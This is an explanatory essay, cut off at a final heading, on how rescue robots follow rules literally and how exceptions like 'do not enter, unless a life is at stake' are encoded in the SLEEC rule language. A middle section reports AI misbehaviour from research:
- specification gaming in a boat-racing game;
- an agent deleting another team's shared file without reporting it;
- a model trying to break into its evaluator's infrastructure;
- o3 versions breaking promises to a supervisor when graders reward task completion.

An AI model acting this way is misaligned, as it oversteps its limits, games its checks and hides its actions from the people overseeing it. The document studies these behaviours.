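# Literal rule-following in autonomous systems and the encoding of moral rules for rescue robots

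## What do rescue robots do, and what does it mean for one to follow a rule?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses at least some of its own actions. It acts on a specification, meaning the instructions, rules or objective that people have given it in a form it can use. The intended behaviour is what those people wanted it to do, whether or not they wrote it down. When the two differ, the system follows the specification, which is what people usually mean when they call a machine literal. The result is often only a nuisance, but in rescue work it can be much worse, because a robot may have orders to keep out of a place where someone is dying.

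A rescue robot lets responders look at, measure or handle things at a disaster site from a distance. According to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), responders first used ground robots this way in 2001, to inspect the ruins of the World Trade Center and search for victims. Responders have since used such robots at earthquakes, mine accidents, hurricanes and nuclear disasters.

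### What the robots do on the ground, in the air and in water

Ground robots mostly go where it would be too dangerous to send a person. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission at a German chemical plant that had caught fire in November 2024. Two weeks after the fire, a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in a damaged reactor. The crisis team wanted to make it harmless by letting in a second gas, but this meant opening a valve beside the reactor, which might itself set off an explosion. The responders chose a robot small enough to be carried up the narrow staircase. They steered it from more than 200 metres away and pulled the valve lever with a loop of metal rope fixed to an extension of the robot's arm. The valve opened without causing an explosion.

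Other ground robots carry sensors or move heavy objects. UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* reports that Kyiv's emergency service sends robots to the sites of Russian missile and drone strikes, and that one of them can lift cars. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security reported a trial in El Paso of a four-legged robot with cameras and an arm. The department envisions users such as bomb technicians, who could inspect a hazard without approaching it, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026).

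Drones mainly take pictures. At recent disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could transmit or interpret, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025). In the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, a program did part of the interpretation, grading damage to 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

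Robots that work in water inspect submerged structures and search for people. After the 2011 earthquakes in Japan, responders used underwater robots to look for the missing (*Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall*, 2021).

### How much the robots decide themselves

People still steer most rescue robots. *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) describes them as tools for trained personnel and gives the example of Colossus, the firefighting robot used at Notre-Dame in 2019. The head of Kyiv's robot team trained in Austria and Germany. In German fire and flood missions, equipment could stand idle when no suitably trained operator was present, according to *Zephyron* (2026), which summarises a report from the German Rescue Robotics Center.

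The chemical-plant mission shows how little a deployed robot may decide for itself. Operators drove it by camera, in poor light, and needed about ten minutes to cover a short distance. A member of the plant's crisis team sat with them and confirmed that they had the correct reactor and valve. Researchers had built a box of sensors and computers for this robot, with software to help its operator search and explore. The team removed the box because it needed Wi-Fi, which nobody could set up over that distance in the time available, and because it had no protection against water or corrosive air. The conditions that made a robot necessary therefore also ruled out its more autonomous equipment. This is a single mission, but such obstacles are common at disasters.

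Machine judgement has advanced further in reading images than in controlling movement. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report testing the damage-grading program CLARKE at an exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026. Pilots flew the drones and stitched the pictures into maps. CLARKE then labelled the buildings and roads, and a data manager was to check the labels before emergency managers received them. The program scored 0.834 on buildings, where 1 is perfect, but only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so the score is little guide to how well it spots a damaged one. It did badly on roads, labelling 35.3% of the road length as damaged when the true share was about 5%, and Manzini and colleagues judge the road labelling unfit for operational use.

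Robots at competitions and in laboratories do more by themselves. RoboCup Rescue, a long-running contest for rescue robots, drew 23 teams in 2026. One of its courses is a maze that tests whether a robot can explore, build a map and find objects on its own. In *SPARC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a companion contest, still in preparation, in which every team will use the same four-legged, wheeled robot. Its scoring will favour autonomy but still give some points for remote control, and teams will have to report autonomous and steered runs separately. This distinction is also useful to readers of robotics news, since a film of a robot crossing rubble seldom shows whether someone is steering it.

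The largest recent test of this sort was the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Organisers simulated a tornado strike on an open-air market with 54 casualties, some of them trapped in collapsed buildings and basements. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three robot dogs. In the 2025 round, teams earned points for each element of an injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong submissions, according to DARPA's *systems competition* page. The robots' job, then, is to find and assess people. Human responders use the results to decide where to send help, as the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* explains.

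At a Chinese national contest in Guangzhou in October 2026, robots also went into the simulated disasters first while human teammates directed them from a safe distance, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026).

More autonomy than this would help in practice, because steering strains operators and can break down under stress or when there are many robots, and a disaster may leave no reliable communications, as *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (2025) points out. A person steering a robot can remember an order such as "stay out of the boiler room" and what they know about the reason for it. Once the robot picks its own route, or the radio fails, the order has to be stored in the robot. Most existing rescue systems cannot process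 an order worded this way. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) gives the example "avoid areas with chemical leakage". Somebody must first translate such an order into something the robot can detect or look up on a map.

### What the ethical literature has covered

A 2021 scoping review (a survey of how much research exists on a subject) found little academic work on the ethics of rescue robots. The reviewers searched five databases and got 429 results, but only six papers, none older than 2008, met their criteria. A paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and treat the ethics of rescue or disaster robots as a main subject or in a section of its own, which excluded related work on humanitarian drones. Six is therefore probably an undercount, but it is still a very small number for a technology that had been in use for twenty years.

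The reviewers sorted the concerns in these papers under seven headings: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, the replacement of human labour, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust. Fairness came up most often, in four of the six papers. Brandão and colleagues (2020) imagined a drone that recharges in a city centre full of students. It finds many people quickly, but most of them are young and likely to survive anyway, while older people further out wait. Harbers and colleagues (2017) observed that when an unsupervised robot does harm, the operator, the software developer or the manufacturer might be to blame, and that responsibility is harder to assign if the robot made a choice nobody had explicitly programmed. Only one of the six papers looked at real deployments, while the others relied on scenarios, simulations or discussions with people in the field.

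The later *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* (Chitikena, Sanfilippo and Ma, 2023) covers ethical and design issues together, focusing mostly on snake-like robots that can enter confined spaces. It argues that developers should address the ethical questions while designing the robot. None of the review's seven headings deals directly with a robot whose instructions conflict with a victim's needs. Responsibility comes closest, but it concerns who answers for the robot's choice afterwards rather than what the robot should do, which depends first on its rules.

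### Trigger, guard and response

A rule for a robot has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a guard, which is a condition that must also hold, and a response, which is the action the rule then requires or forbids. In the rule "when you detect a person, and the radio link is working, report the position", the detection is the trigger, the working link is the guard and the report is the response. If the link is down at the moment of detection, the robot reports nothing. It may also report nothing when the link comes back a minute later, because no new detection has occurred. Designers who want the robot to report late have to specify this in the rules.

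A rule of this form can express an obligation, which requires an action, or a prohibition, which forbids one. It can also express a permission, which allows an action without requiring it. Logicians commonly define all of these through obligation. If O(a) means that the robot must do a, then:

- a prohibition on a is O(not a), an obligation to refrain from a;
- a permission to do a is not-O(not a), the absence of any obligation to refrain.

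Under this definition, the robot is permitted to do anything its rules don't cover. A cautious designer might choose the opposite default and let the robot do only what some rule explicitly allows. The choice makes a large difference, but only when something happens that the rules don't cover.

Obligations and prohibitions also differ in when a robot breaks them. A robot breaks a ban on entering a room when it crosses the threshold, but there is no definite moment when it breaks an order to bring someone out unless the order has a deadline. Without one, a robot that is still on its way after six hours has not, strictly speaking, disobeyed.

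A forbidden area is a place the robot's rules prohibit it from entering for safety, legal or other reasons, such as a drone's no-fly zone. The trigger for this prohibition might be that the next step of the planned route would cross the area's boundary, and the guard might be that the marking is currently in force. The response is that the robot does not take the step. Designers can add a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the response when the clause's condition holds.

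All of this depends on the robot's perception, because a trigger or guard can only refer to what the robot can detect. Suppose a dispatch system used CLARKE's road labels and had a rule against sending vehicles down roads labelled as damaged. At the Florida and Missouri exercise, it would have followed the rule perfectly and still closed about a third of the road length, most of which was sound.

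### Specification, intended behaviour and two ways of checking

An example from rescue robotics shows how a robot's specification can differ from the behaviour its designers intend. The novelist Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids his fictional robots to injure humans. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a blog post from an American centre for rescue robotics, recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met this law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided sources of heat. Because people are warm, heat served as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers cared about. In a demonstration, avoiding heat would look the same as avoiding people, but the robot would also needlessly avoid a hot engine and might fail to avoid a person chilled by floodwater.

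Engineers therefore check whether a system obeys its specification (verification) and whether the specification matches the intended behaviour (validation). Lichtenfeld and colleagues do not use these terms for their mission, but it provides an example of each. The mission plan required the robot to turn the valve by at least 45 degrees. Comparing camera pictures of the lever before and after could verify that. The purpose of turning the valve was to let protective gas flow into the reactor, but in a plant damaged by fire, a lever can turn without anything flowing. So the fire brigade flew a drone outside the building to film a flowmeter, which confirmed that the gas was moving. That reading bears on validation because it tested whether turning the valve by 45 degrees was the right requirement.

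The heat-avoiding robot would pass verification and fail validation. Testing it against its specification with more heat sources would not reveal the fault. To find it, someone has to compare the specification with what people wanted, which is hard to do for situations nobody has thought of yet.

### A robot in a flooded plant

In a hypothetical case, responders send a robot into a flooded chemical plant to bring out a worker, whom they identify by name. They also tell the robot not to enter an area marked on its map. Once inside the plant, the robot detects what may be a second person in the marked area.

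The order to bring out the worker is an obligation that covers one person, and the order to keep out of the marked area is a prohibition. Neither order mentions a second person. The detected signal may come from someone who needs help or from an object that gives similar readings.

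## Why does a system that obeys its instructions still do what nobody wanted?

The robot in the flooded plant can bring out the named worker, stay clear of the marked area, and still leave someone to drown. It has obeyed both orders, and no part of it has malfunctioned. This can happen because nobody thought to state a condition, because the two orders were not ranked, because a word's meaning is unclear in a new case, or because a proxy no longer matches what it was meant to represent. It helps to distinguish these causes because each needs a different fix.

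### Conditions that nobody stated

In the case as described, the order was incomplete. The responders knew of one worker, so they wrote an order about one worker. If anyone had asked them whether the robot should also help a second person, they would have said yes. They can add the missing condition, but the next mission will involve situations the order still doesn't cover, such as a worker whom the robot cannot move without injuring, or one who has already walked out by another door.

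A rule that listed every requirement for an action to succeed would be almost impossible to apply. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Anyone can think of further requirements. The paper also imagines setting someone the old puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat for two. The solver suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle does not exclude one. When the questioner excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and later that a sea monster might swallow it.

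McCarthy's answer is to write the rule as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it", and to let the program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. He called this kind of assumption circumscription. In its general form, it lets a program conjecture that the objects it can show to have a property are the only objects that have it. Suppose the flooded-plant robot has a single fact about people, namely that the worker is a person in the plant. Circumscription then gives:

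- for every x, if x is a person in the plant, then x is the worker.

The robot can plan on that basis. If its detector adds a second person to the facts, the conclusion no longer follows and the robot drops it. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from a set of facts also follows from any larger set that contains them, so new information can never undo it. Logicians call reasoning without this property non-monotonic. A robot needs some form of non-monotonic reasoning to act on an assumption and give it up later.

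With circumscription, designers don't have to list every exception in the rule, but they must still supply the facts the robot needs to infer that an exception has arisen. McCarthy warns that the conclusion is correct only if it takes all the relevant facts into account, and that outside puzzles it remains a conjecture. Even if the flooded-plant robot correctly gave up the assumption that the worker is alone, it could still do nothing, because it has no rule about anyone else.

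### Two orders and no ranking

Suppose the responders had foreseen this and added an instruction to help anyone the robot detects. The robot is now both required to enter the marked area and forbidden to enter it, so it will break an instruction whatever it does. If neither instruction outranks the other, the outcome may depend on a detail of the software that nobody chose for moral reasons. The program might, for example, check the instructions in the order someone typed them and act on the first that applies, in which case the typing order would determine whether the robot tries to save the person in the marked area.

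This gap is easy to overlook because orders given to people often contain it, and it does little harm in those cases. A firefighter given both orders would decide which takes priority or ask.

### What counts as entering

Suppose next that the responders rank the orders and put the ban first because a robot driving into the area might set off an explosion. The robot stops at the boundary. It could still reach across with its arm and hold out a rope, but it is unclear whether this would count as entering. The responders were thinking of a robot that drives in, and the word "enter" was clear enough for that case.

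Legal philosophers have argued about such words since 1958, when H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller published opposing articles in the Harvard Law Review. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) considers a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word must have a core of standard cases where nobody doubts that it applies, since otherwise people could not use it to communicate rules. He called the debatable cases around this core a penumbra. Logic cannot settle them, because it applies only after someone has decided whether the thing in question is a vehicle, and Hart wrote that somebody has to take responsibility for that decision.

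With a robot, the person who decides what counts as an entry is usually a programmer, who may not notice making the decision. An arm across the line is not an entry if the software checks the position of the robot's base against the map, but it is if the software checks the outline of the whole machine. Either check returns a definite answer in every case, including cases the responders would have wanted to discuss.

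Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that even Hart's core depends on more than the meaning of words. He imagined that local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but keeping it out hardly seems to be the purpose of the rule. In Fuller's view, people find the rule easy to apply to cars because they can see roughly what its purpose is. Whether the purpose is quiet or the safety of people walking there, a noisy car has to stay out.

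Another of Fuller's examples, which fits machines better, is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was not yet asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the pillow and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thinks not. A machine with an accurate sleep detector would fine the passenger and release the man with the pillow, and a better detector would only make it do this more reliably.

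Horn (1995), in *Vehicles of Meaning*, asked whether an ordinance prohibiting all vehicles from a park exempts ambulances and, if so, whether the exemption comes from the word "all" or the word "vehicle". *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, discusses a version by the legal scholar Richard Fallon in which someone in the park has had a bad fall or a heart attack. One possible answer it discusses is that the rule does exclude the ambulance, but the gatekeeper should perhaps let it in anyway.

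A human gatekeeper would let the ambulance in on any of these readings, so the town can leave this question open. A robot's designers have to choose a reading. They can write the exemption into the definition of "vehicle", or they can add a defeater to the rule. If they regard the entry as a justified breach, they have to give the robot some authority to break rules, which is a much larger step.

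Hart and Fuller also seem to disagree about how people read rules, and this can be tested. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, ran four studies. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to spare customers any nuisance, after one had run about barking. They then judged whether various people had broken the rule, such as a woman with a dog in her bag so still that it could pass for a toy, or someone who brought in a stuffed dog. Across the studies, the rule's text and its purpose both affected the verdicts, but the text had the stronger effect. People stayed closer to the text when the conditions encouraged analysis, and gave moral considerations more weight in spontaneous judgements.

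The volunteers in that first study were mostly young people recruited through social media, so the study is weak evidence about emergency crews. But if crews are similar, a person who briefs a robot is used to listeners who consider both the wording of an instruction and its purpose, and who weigh the two differently depending on the circumstances, while the robot has only the wording.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

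In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) explains why the wording of even a carefully written rule can diverge from its purpose. A rule covers a whole class of cases, and that class seldom matches the reason for the rule exactly. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it also bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Similarly, "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but does not exclude a bear. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in circumstances nobody could have imagined when it was written.

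Suppose the responders marked the area in the flooded plant because a tank there was leaking. Once someone seals the tank, the ban covers too much. If the floodwater has carried the chemical into the next corridor, the ban covers too little, and the robot may take the worker through the chemical. The marking is a proxy for danger, and it doesn't update when the danger moves. The robot also relies on proxies to interpret its sensor data. If its software treats movement as the sign of a living person, it may report a drifting barrel and miss someone who is unconscious. A care robot that waits for a spoken "yes" before helping would likewise leave an unconscious person without help.

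Schauer thinks a rule can cover too much or too little without being defective. As DeCew explains in a review of his book on rules, a counterexample raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. For Schauer, people follow a rule even where it serves its purpose badly. If they drop it whenever that happens, it was only a rule of thumb. He adds that narrowing a no-dogs rule to let in a guide dog seems to assert less authority than extending it to bears, but that this depends on which official errors one fears more. With the rescue robot, narrowing is often the riskier change, because a robot that avoids an extra corridor loses some time, while one that decides a marking no longer applies may cause an explosion.

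Giving the robot the rule's purpose instead of the rule does not remove the difficulty. Schauer's *Formalism* (1988) supposes that the park rule exists to preserve quiet, and that quiet matters because it gives the residents pleasure. A local woman who has won six Olympic gold medals comes home with a popular president who cannot walk, and the park is the only suitable place for their motorcade. Preserving quiet would require keeping the motorcade out, but pleasing the residents would require letting it in. Each purpose has another behind it, and a purpose, once written down, can misfire as a rule can. In the plant, the ban may exist to prevent an explosion, and preventing one may matter because it protects lives, including that of the person inside the marked area. Even a machine that inferred its users' purposes would have to stop at some point in this chain.

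### Machines that find the loophole

A robot that only executes rules fails when a mission happens to produce a case that its rules don't cover or get wrong. Other systems optimise, which means they search for behaviour that achieves an objective their designers gave them, usually to make a number as large as possible.

Suppose the robot learns in simulation and earns a point each time it brings a person to the exit. It might score best by carrying the same worker out, back in and out again. An optimiser is likely to find a scoring flaw like this because exploiting it is an easy way to earn points, whereas a robot executing written rules would find it only by accident.

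The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He reported that draughts programs that learned could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. A similar machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales and ghost stories that grants wishes literally. In W.W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

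Wiener concluded that people should check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning concerned machines that people cannot effectively interfere with after starting them, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. An operator with a good radio link to a slow robot has time to notice a mistake and stop it. If the robot is deep inside a building and the link is down, the operator cannot intervene, so Wiener's warning applies.

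Researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets an objective as written but in a way its designers did not want. In a classic case from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the course.

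A learning system can also go wrong when its objective is sound. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program whose designers correctly rewarded it for collecting a coin. The program learned to run to the right instead, which worked equally well in training.

### How often current systems do this

Most of the recent evidence concerns AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has run the test's 25 scenarios on 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 62.8% for Google's Gemini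 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent seems more likely to have broken a condition nobody stated than to have exploited a clever loophole, so the cheating rates probably combine more than one cause of the gap between what a system is told to do and what people want.

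*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes a situation closer to the flooded plant. AISI asked models to break into simulated computer systems, but only within set limits, so each model had both a goal and a forbidden area. Every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat. The rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal.

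In one of these tests, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed because AISI had secured its systems well. A rescue robot obliged to reach a victim would face a similar situation if every permitted route were blocked. Questioning a system afterwards may not reveal much. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

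Højmark and colleagues tested whether training makes models more responsive to whatever scores them. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

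| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. These were unfinished versions, not a product that people use, but the figures reveal a problem for testing. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

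None of these measurements involved a robot. They are relevant to a rescue robot that learns from a score or uses a language model to plan. A robot that only executes written rules does not search for ways around them.

### The case for literal obedience

This is one reason to want a machine that does exactly what its instructions require. Schauer offers others in *Formalism*, but he first concedes that someone bound by rules can never do better than a person who weighs everything correctly, and will sometimes do worse. He recalls a surgeon in Bologna who opened a patient's vein during an emergency operation outdoors and was prosecuted under a law against drawing blood in the streets.

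Almost anyone would excuse the surgeon, but Schauer asks whether a particular decision-maker should have the power to judge which results are absurd, since whoever can make good exceptions can also make bad ones. A robot that follows its orders literally leaves this power with the responders, who may know that the signal in the marked area comes from a warm pump, or that the area is about to explode.

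Literal obedience also makes a robot predictable. If robots never enter marked areas, a crew can release gas in one without first checking where the robots are. If robots enter whenever doing so would serve the marking's purpose, the crew has to guess whether each robot will enter. Schauer adds that people can predict how a rule will apply only if they and the decision-maker recognise the same things as covered by it. A robot may not meet this condition, because its detector can classify a scene very differently from how a person beside it would.

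The argument for leaving discretion to people also depends on the robot being able to contact them. When the radio link is down, the responders cannot use their authority to make an exception, and the person in the marked area suffers the consequences.

As a compromise, Schauer suggests following the literal rule unless the result would be outrageous. He compares the memorial truck with a quiet electric golf cart that cannot exceed ten miles an hour. Neither threatens the purposes of the park rule, but banning the golf cart is merely a poor result, while banning the memorial is preposterous, so a gatekeeper could keep the golf cart out and let the memorial in. Schauer admits that this might not work with people, who may stop deferring to a rule once they are allowed to look beyond its wording. A robot's designers can set the threshold in advance, but they then have to define "outrageous"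 in terms the robot can detect.

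## How is "do not enter, unless a life is at stake" written for a machine?

A firefighter can follow this order because they know what counts as a life at stake. A robot's designers have to replace "a life is at stake" with something the robot can detect. They also have to decide what the robot should do once the exception applies, which the word "unless" does not specify.

### From a principle to a rule

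One well-developed method for writing such rules covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues introduced it in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), using the example of a robot that helps people get dressed. In their method, a principle such as dignity applies in many settings but is too general for a machine to act on, so a rule specifies what the principle requires in one setting. In a care home, dignity might require the robot to address a resident as "Professor" or "Rabbi" if the resident prefers that title.

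The method has five stages and should involve lawyers, ethicists and users as well as engineers. They first list the principles that matter. They then match these to what the robot can do and write preliminary rules. Next, they look for concerns the rules raise, resolve conflicts where they can, and finally extend the rules with exceptions.

A principle is usually turned into a rule through a proxy. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that supports someone with mild impairments at home. The principle is respect for the person's autonomy, and the proxy is their assent, which the robot can detect by recognising speech. The resulting rule is that when the robot finds the person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent,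 in which case it must not call within that time.

Like the care robot that waits for a spoken "yes", this robot would fail an unconscious person, who cannot assent. In the revised version, the ban applies only if the person is also responsive, and it lasts one minute. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. Designers may therefore have to change the robot as they write the rule. If they cannot find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project, which they count as a good outcome.

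For the flooded plant, the principle of protecting life might become the proxy "the thermal camera detects a person in the marked area", and the principle of avoiding harm might become "the gas sensor reads above a set limit". Neither proxy matches its principle perfectly. Townsend and colleagues accept that applying a principle always takes judgement. With this method, people exercise most of that judgement before the mission starts.

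### The rule language

This method has its own notation for rules, which Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define in full in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. Its vocabulary consists mainly of events and measures. An event, such as a battery warning or an alarm going off, happens at an instant. A measure is a value the robot can look up at any time. It may be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale such as light, moderate or strong wind. By convention, event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one.

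The basic form is "when trigger then response", and the trigger can include a guard that refers to measures. Three further words do most of the work:

- "within" sets a time limit on a response;
- "otherwise" gives a second response if the robot misses the time limit for the first;
- "unless" introduces a defeater.

Getir Yaman and colleagues use a firefighting drone as their example. One of its rules protects the privacy of bystanders:

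```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
otherwise GoHome
```

If the drone starts filming near a person, it has two seconds to warn them. If it fails, perhaps because the loudspeaker is broken, it has to fly home. An ordinary programming form such as "if ... then ... else" could express the same rules. But the lawyers, ethicists and others who helped design the language strongly preferred this form, mainly because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

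### Building the forbidden-area rule

In the simplest version of the forbidden-area rule, the trigger is an event that occurs when the robot reaches the edge of the marked area:

```
when BoundaryReached then not EnterArea within 10 minutes
```

"Within 10 minutes" means that the robot must not enter during the next ten minutes. Getir Yaman and colleagues require a time limit on every prohibition, because otherwise a single trigger would disable the action for good. "Never enter" therefore has to be written as a temporary ban, so a robot that waited at the boundary for eleven minutes could drive in unless something had triggered the rule again. Designers can avoid this by setting a limit longer than the mission.

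The next version adds the exception:

```
when BoundaryReached then not EnterArea within 10 minutes
unless victimInside then EnterArea
```

This rule is stronger than the English order because it obliges the robot to enter when someone is in danger, whereas the order only lifts the ban. To permit entry without requiring it, designers would end the rule after "unless victimInside", since a defeater with no response cancels the rule without replacing it. Which version is better depends on the robot's other tasks. With permission alone, a robot that had orders to fetch the named worker could drive past the second person without breaking its rules.

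The duty to enter also needs a deadline. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition of the language, a robot without one could put off the rescue forever without breaking the rule. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified form of the same language in which a missing time limit means zero, so the robot would have to enter immediately. Writing "within 2 minutes" avoids both results.

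The robot reads its measures only once, immediately after the trigger. If it reaches the boundary, detects nobody, and hears a shout three minutes later, the ban stays in force because victimInside was false when the robot checked it. Designers could add a rule triggered by the shout, but that rule would require the robot to enter while the first rule still forbade entry.

The last version adds a condition under which sending the robot in could kill the person it is meant to save:

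```
when BoundaryReached then not EnterArea within 10 minutes
unless victimInside then EnterArea within 2 minutes
unless explosionRisk then CallOperator within 1 minute
```

### What the second "unless" applies to

Two conditions give four possible situations, and published accounts of the language differ on one of them. Feng and colleagues read "A unless B unless C" as "(A unless B) unless C", so the second exception applies to everything before it. Getir Yaman and colleagues get the same result by checking the last exception first, and for Calinescu and colleagues, too, the outermost true condition determines the outcome.

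Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, place the brackets the other way, as "A unless (B, in which case ... unless C)". The second exception then belongs to the first and has no effect unless the first also holds. The forbidden-area rule gives these results:

| Person detected inside | Explosion risk | Last true exception decides | Second exception depends on the first |
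|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stay out | Stay out |
| Yes | No | Enter | Enter |
| No | Yes | Call the operator | Stay out |
| Yes | Yes | Call the operator | Call the operator |

The disagreement is easy to miss because a common example in this literature does not reveal it. In that example, a care robot opens the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. If the user is dressed and highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains on either reading, because the first and last clauses both require it.

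Whether exceptions are nested does matter in a rule that De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote for a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them; if it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are; if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues treat these exceptions as nested and explain that the nurse exception applies only after encouragement, so that the robot does not interrupt sessions needlessly. Under a strict reading, though, the robot would show the next exercise to a patient who completed every repetition and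 then felt unwell. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that severe problems need handling outside these rules.

Neither reading of the forbidden-area rule is quite what a crew would want when there is gas and nobody inside. On the nested reading, the robot stays out but doesn't report the gas. On the other reading, it reports the gas, but the call replaces the ban, so the robot could call the operator and then drive in without waiting for an answer. Both readings also allow this when there is gas and a person inside.

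Curly brackets, which the language provides, can settle which exception belongs to which response, but they do not restore the ban. It is safer to avoid the chain and write three rules:

```
when BoundaryReached and ((not victimInside) or explosionRisk)
then not EnterArea within 10 minutes

when BoundaryReached and victimInside and (not explosionRisk)
then EnterArea within 2 minutes

when BoundaryReached and explosionRisk
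then CallOperator within 1 minute
```

These rules are longer and less like English, but each response is now written next to its full condition, and the robot both stays out and calls the operator whenever there is gas. The rules still don't cover a robot that cannot reach the operator. Designers can add an "otherwise" clause to the last rule for that case, but they must first decide whether to rank the risk of an explosion above the life of the person inside.

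### Turning the rule into logic

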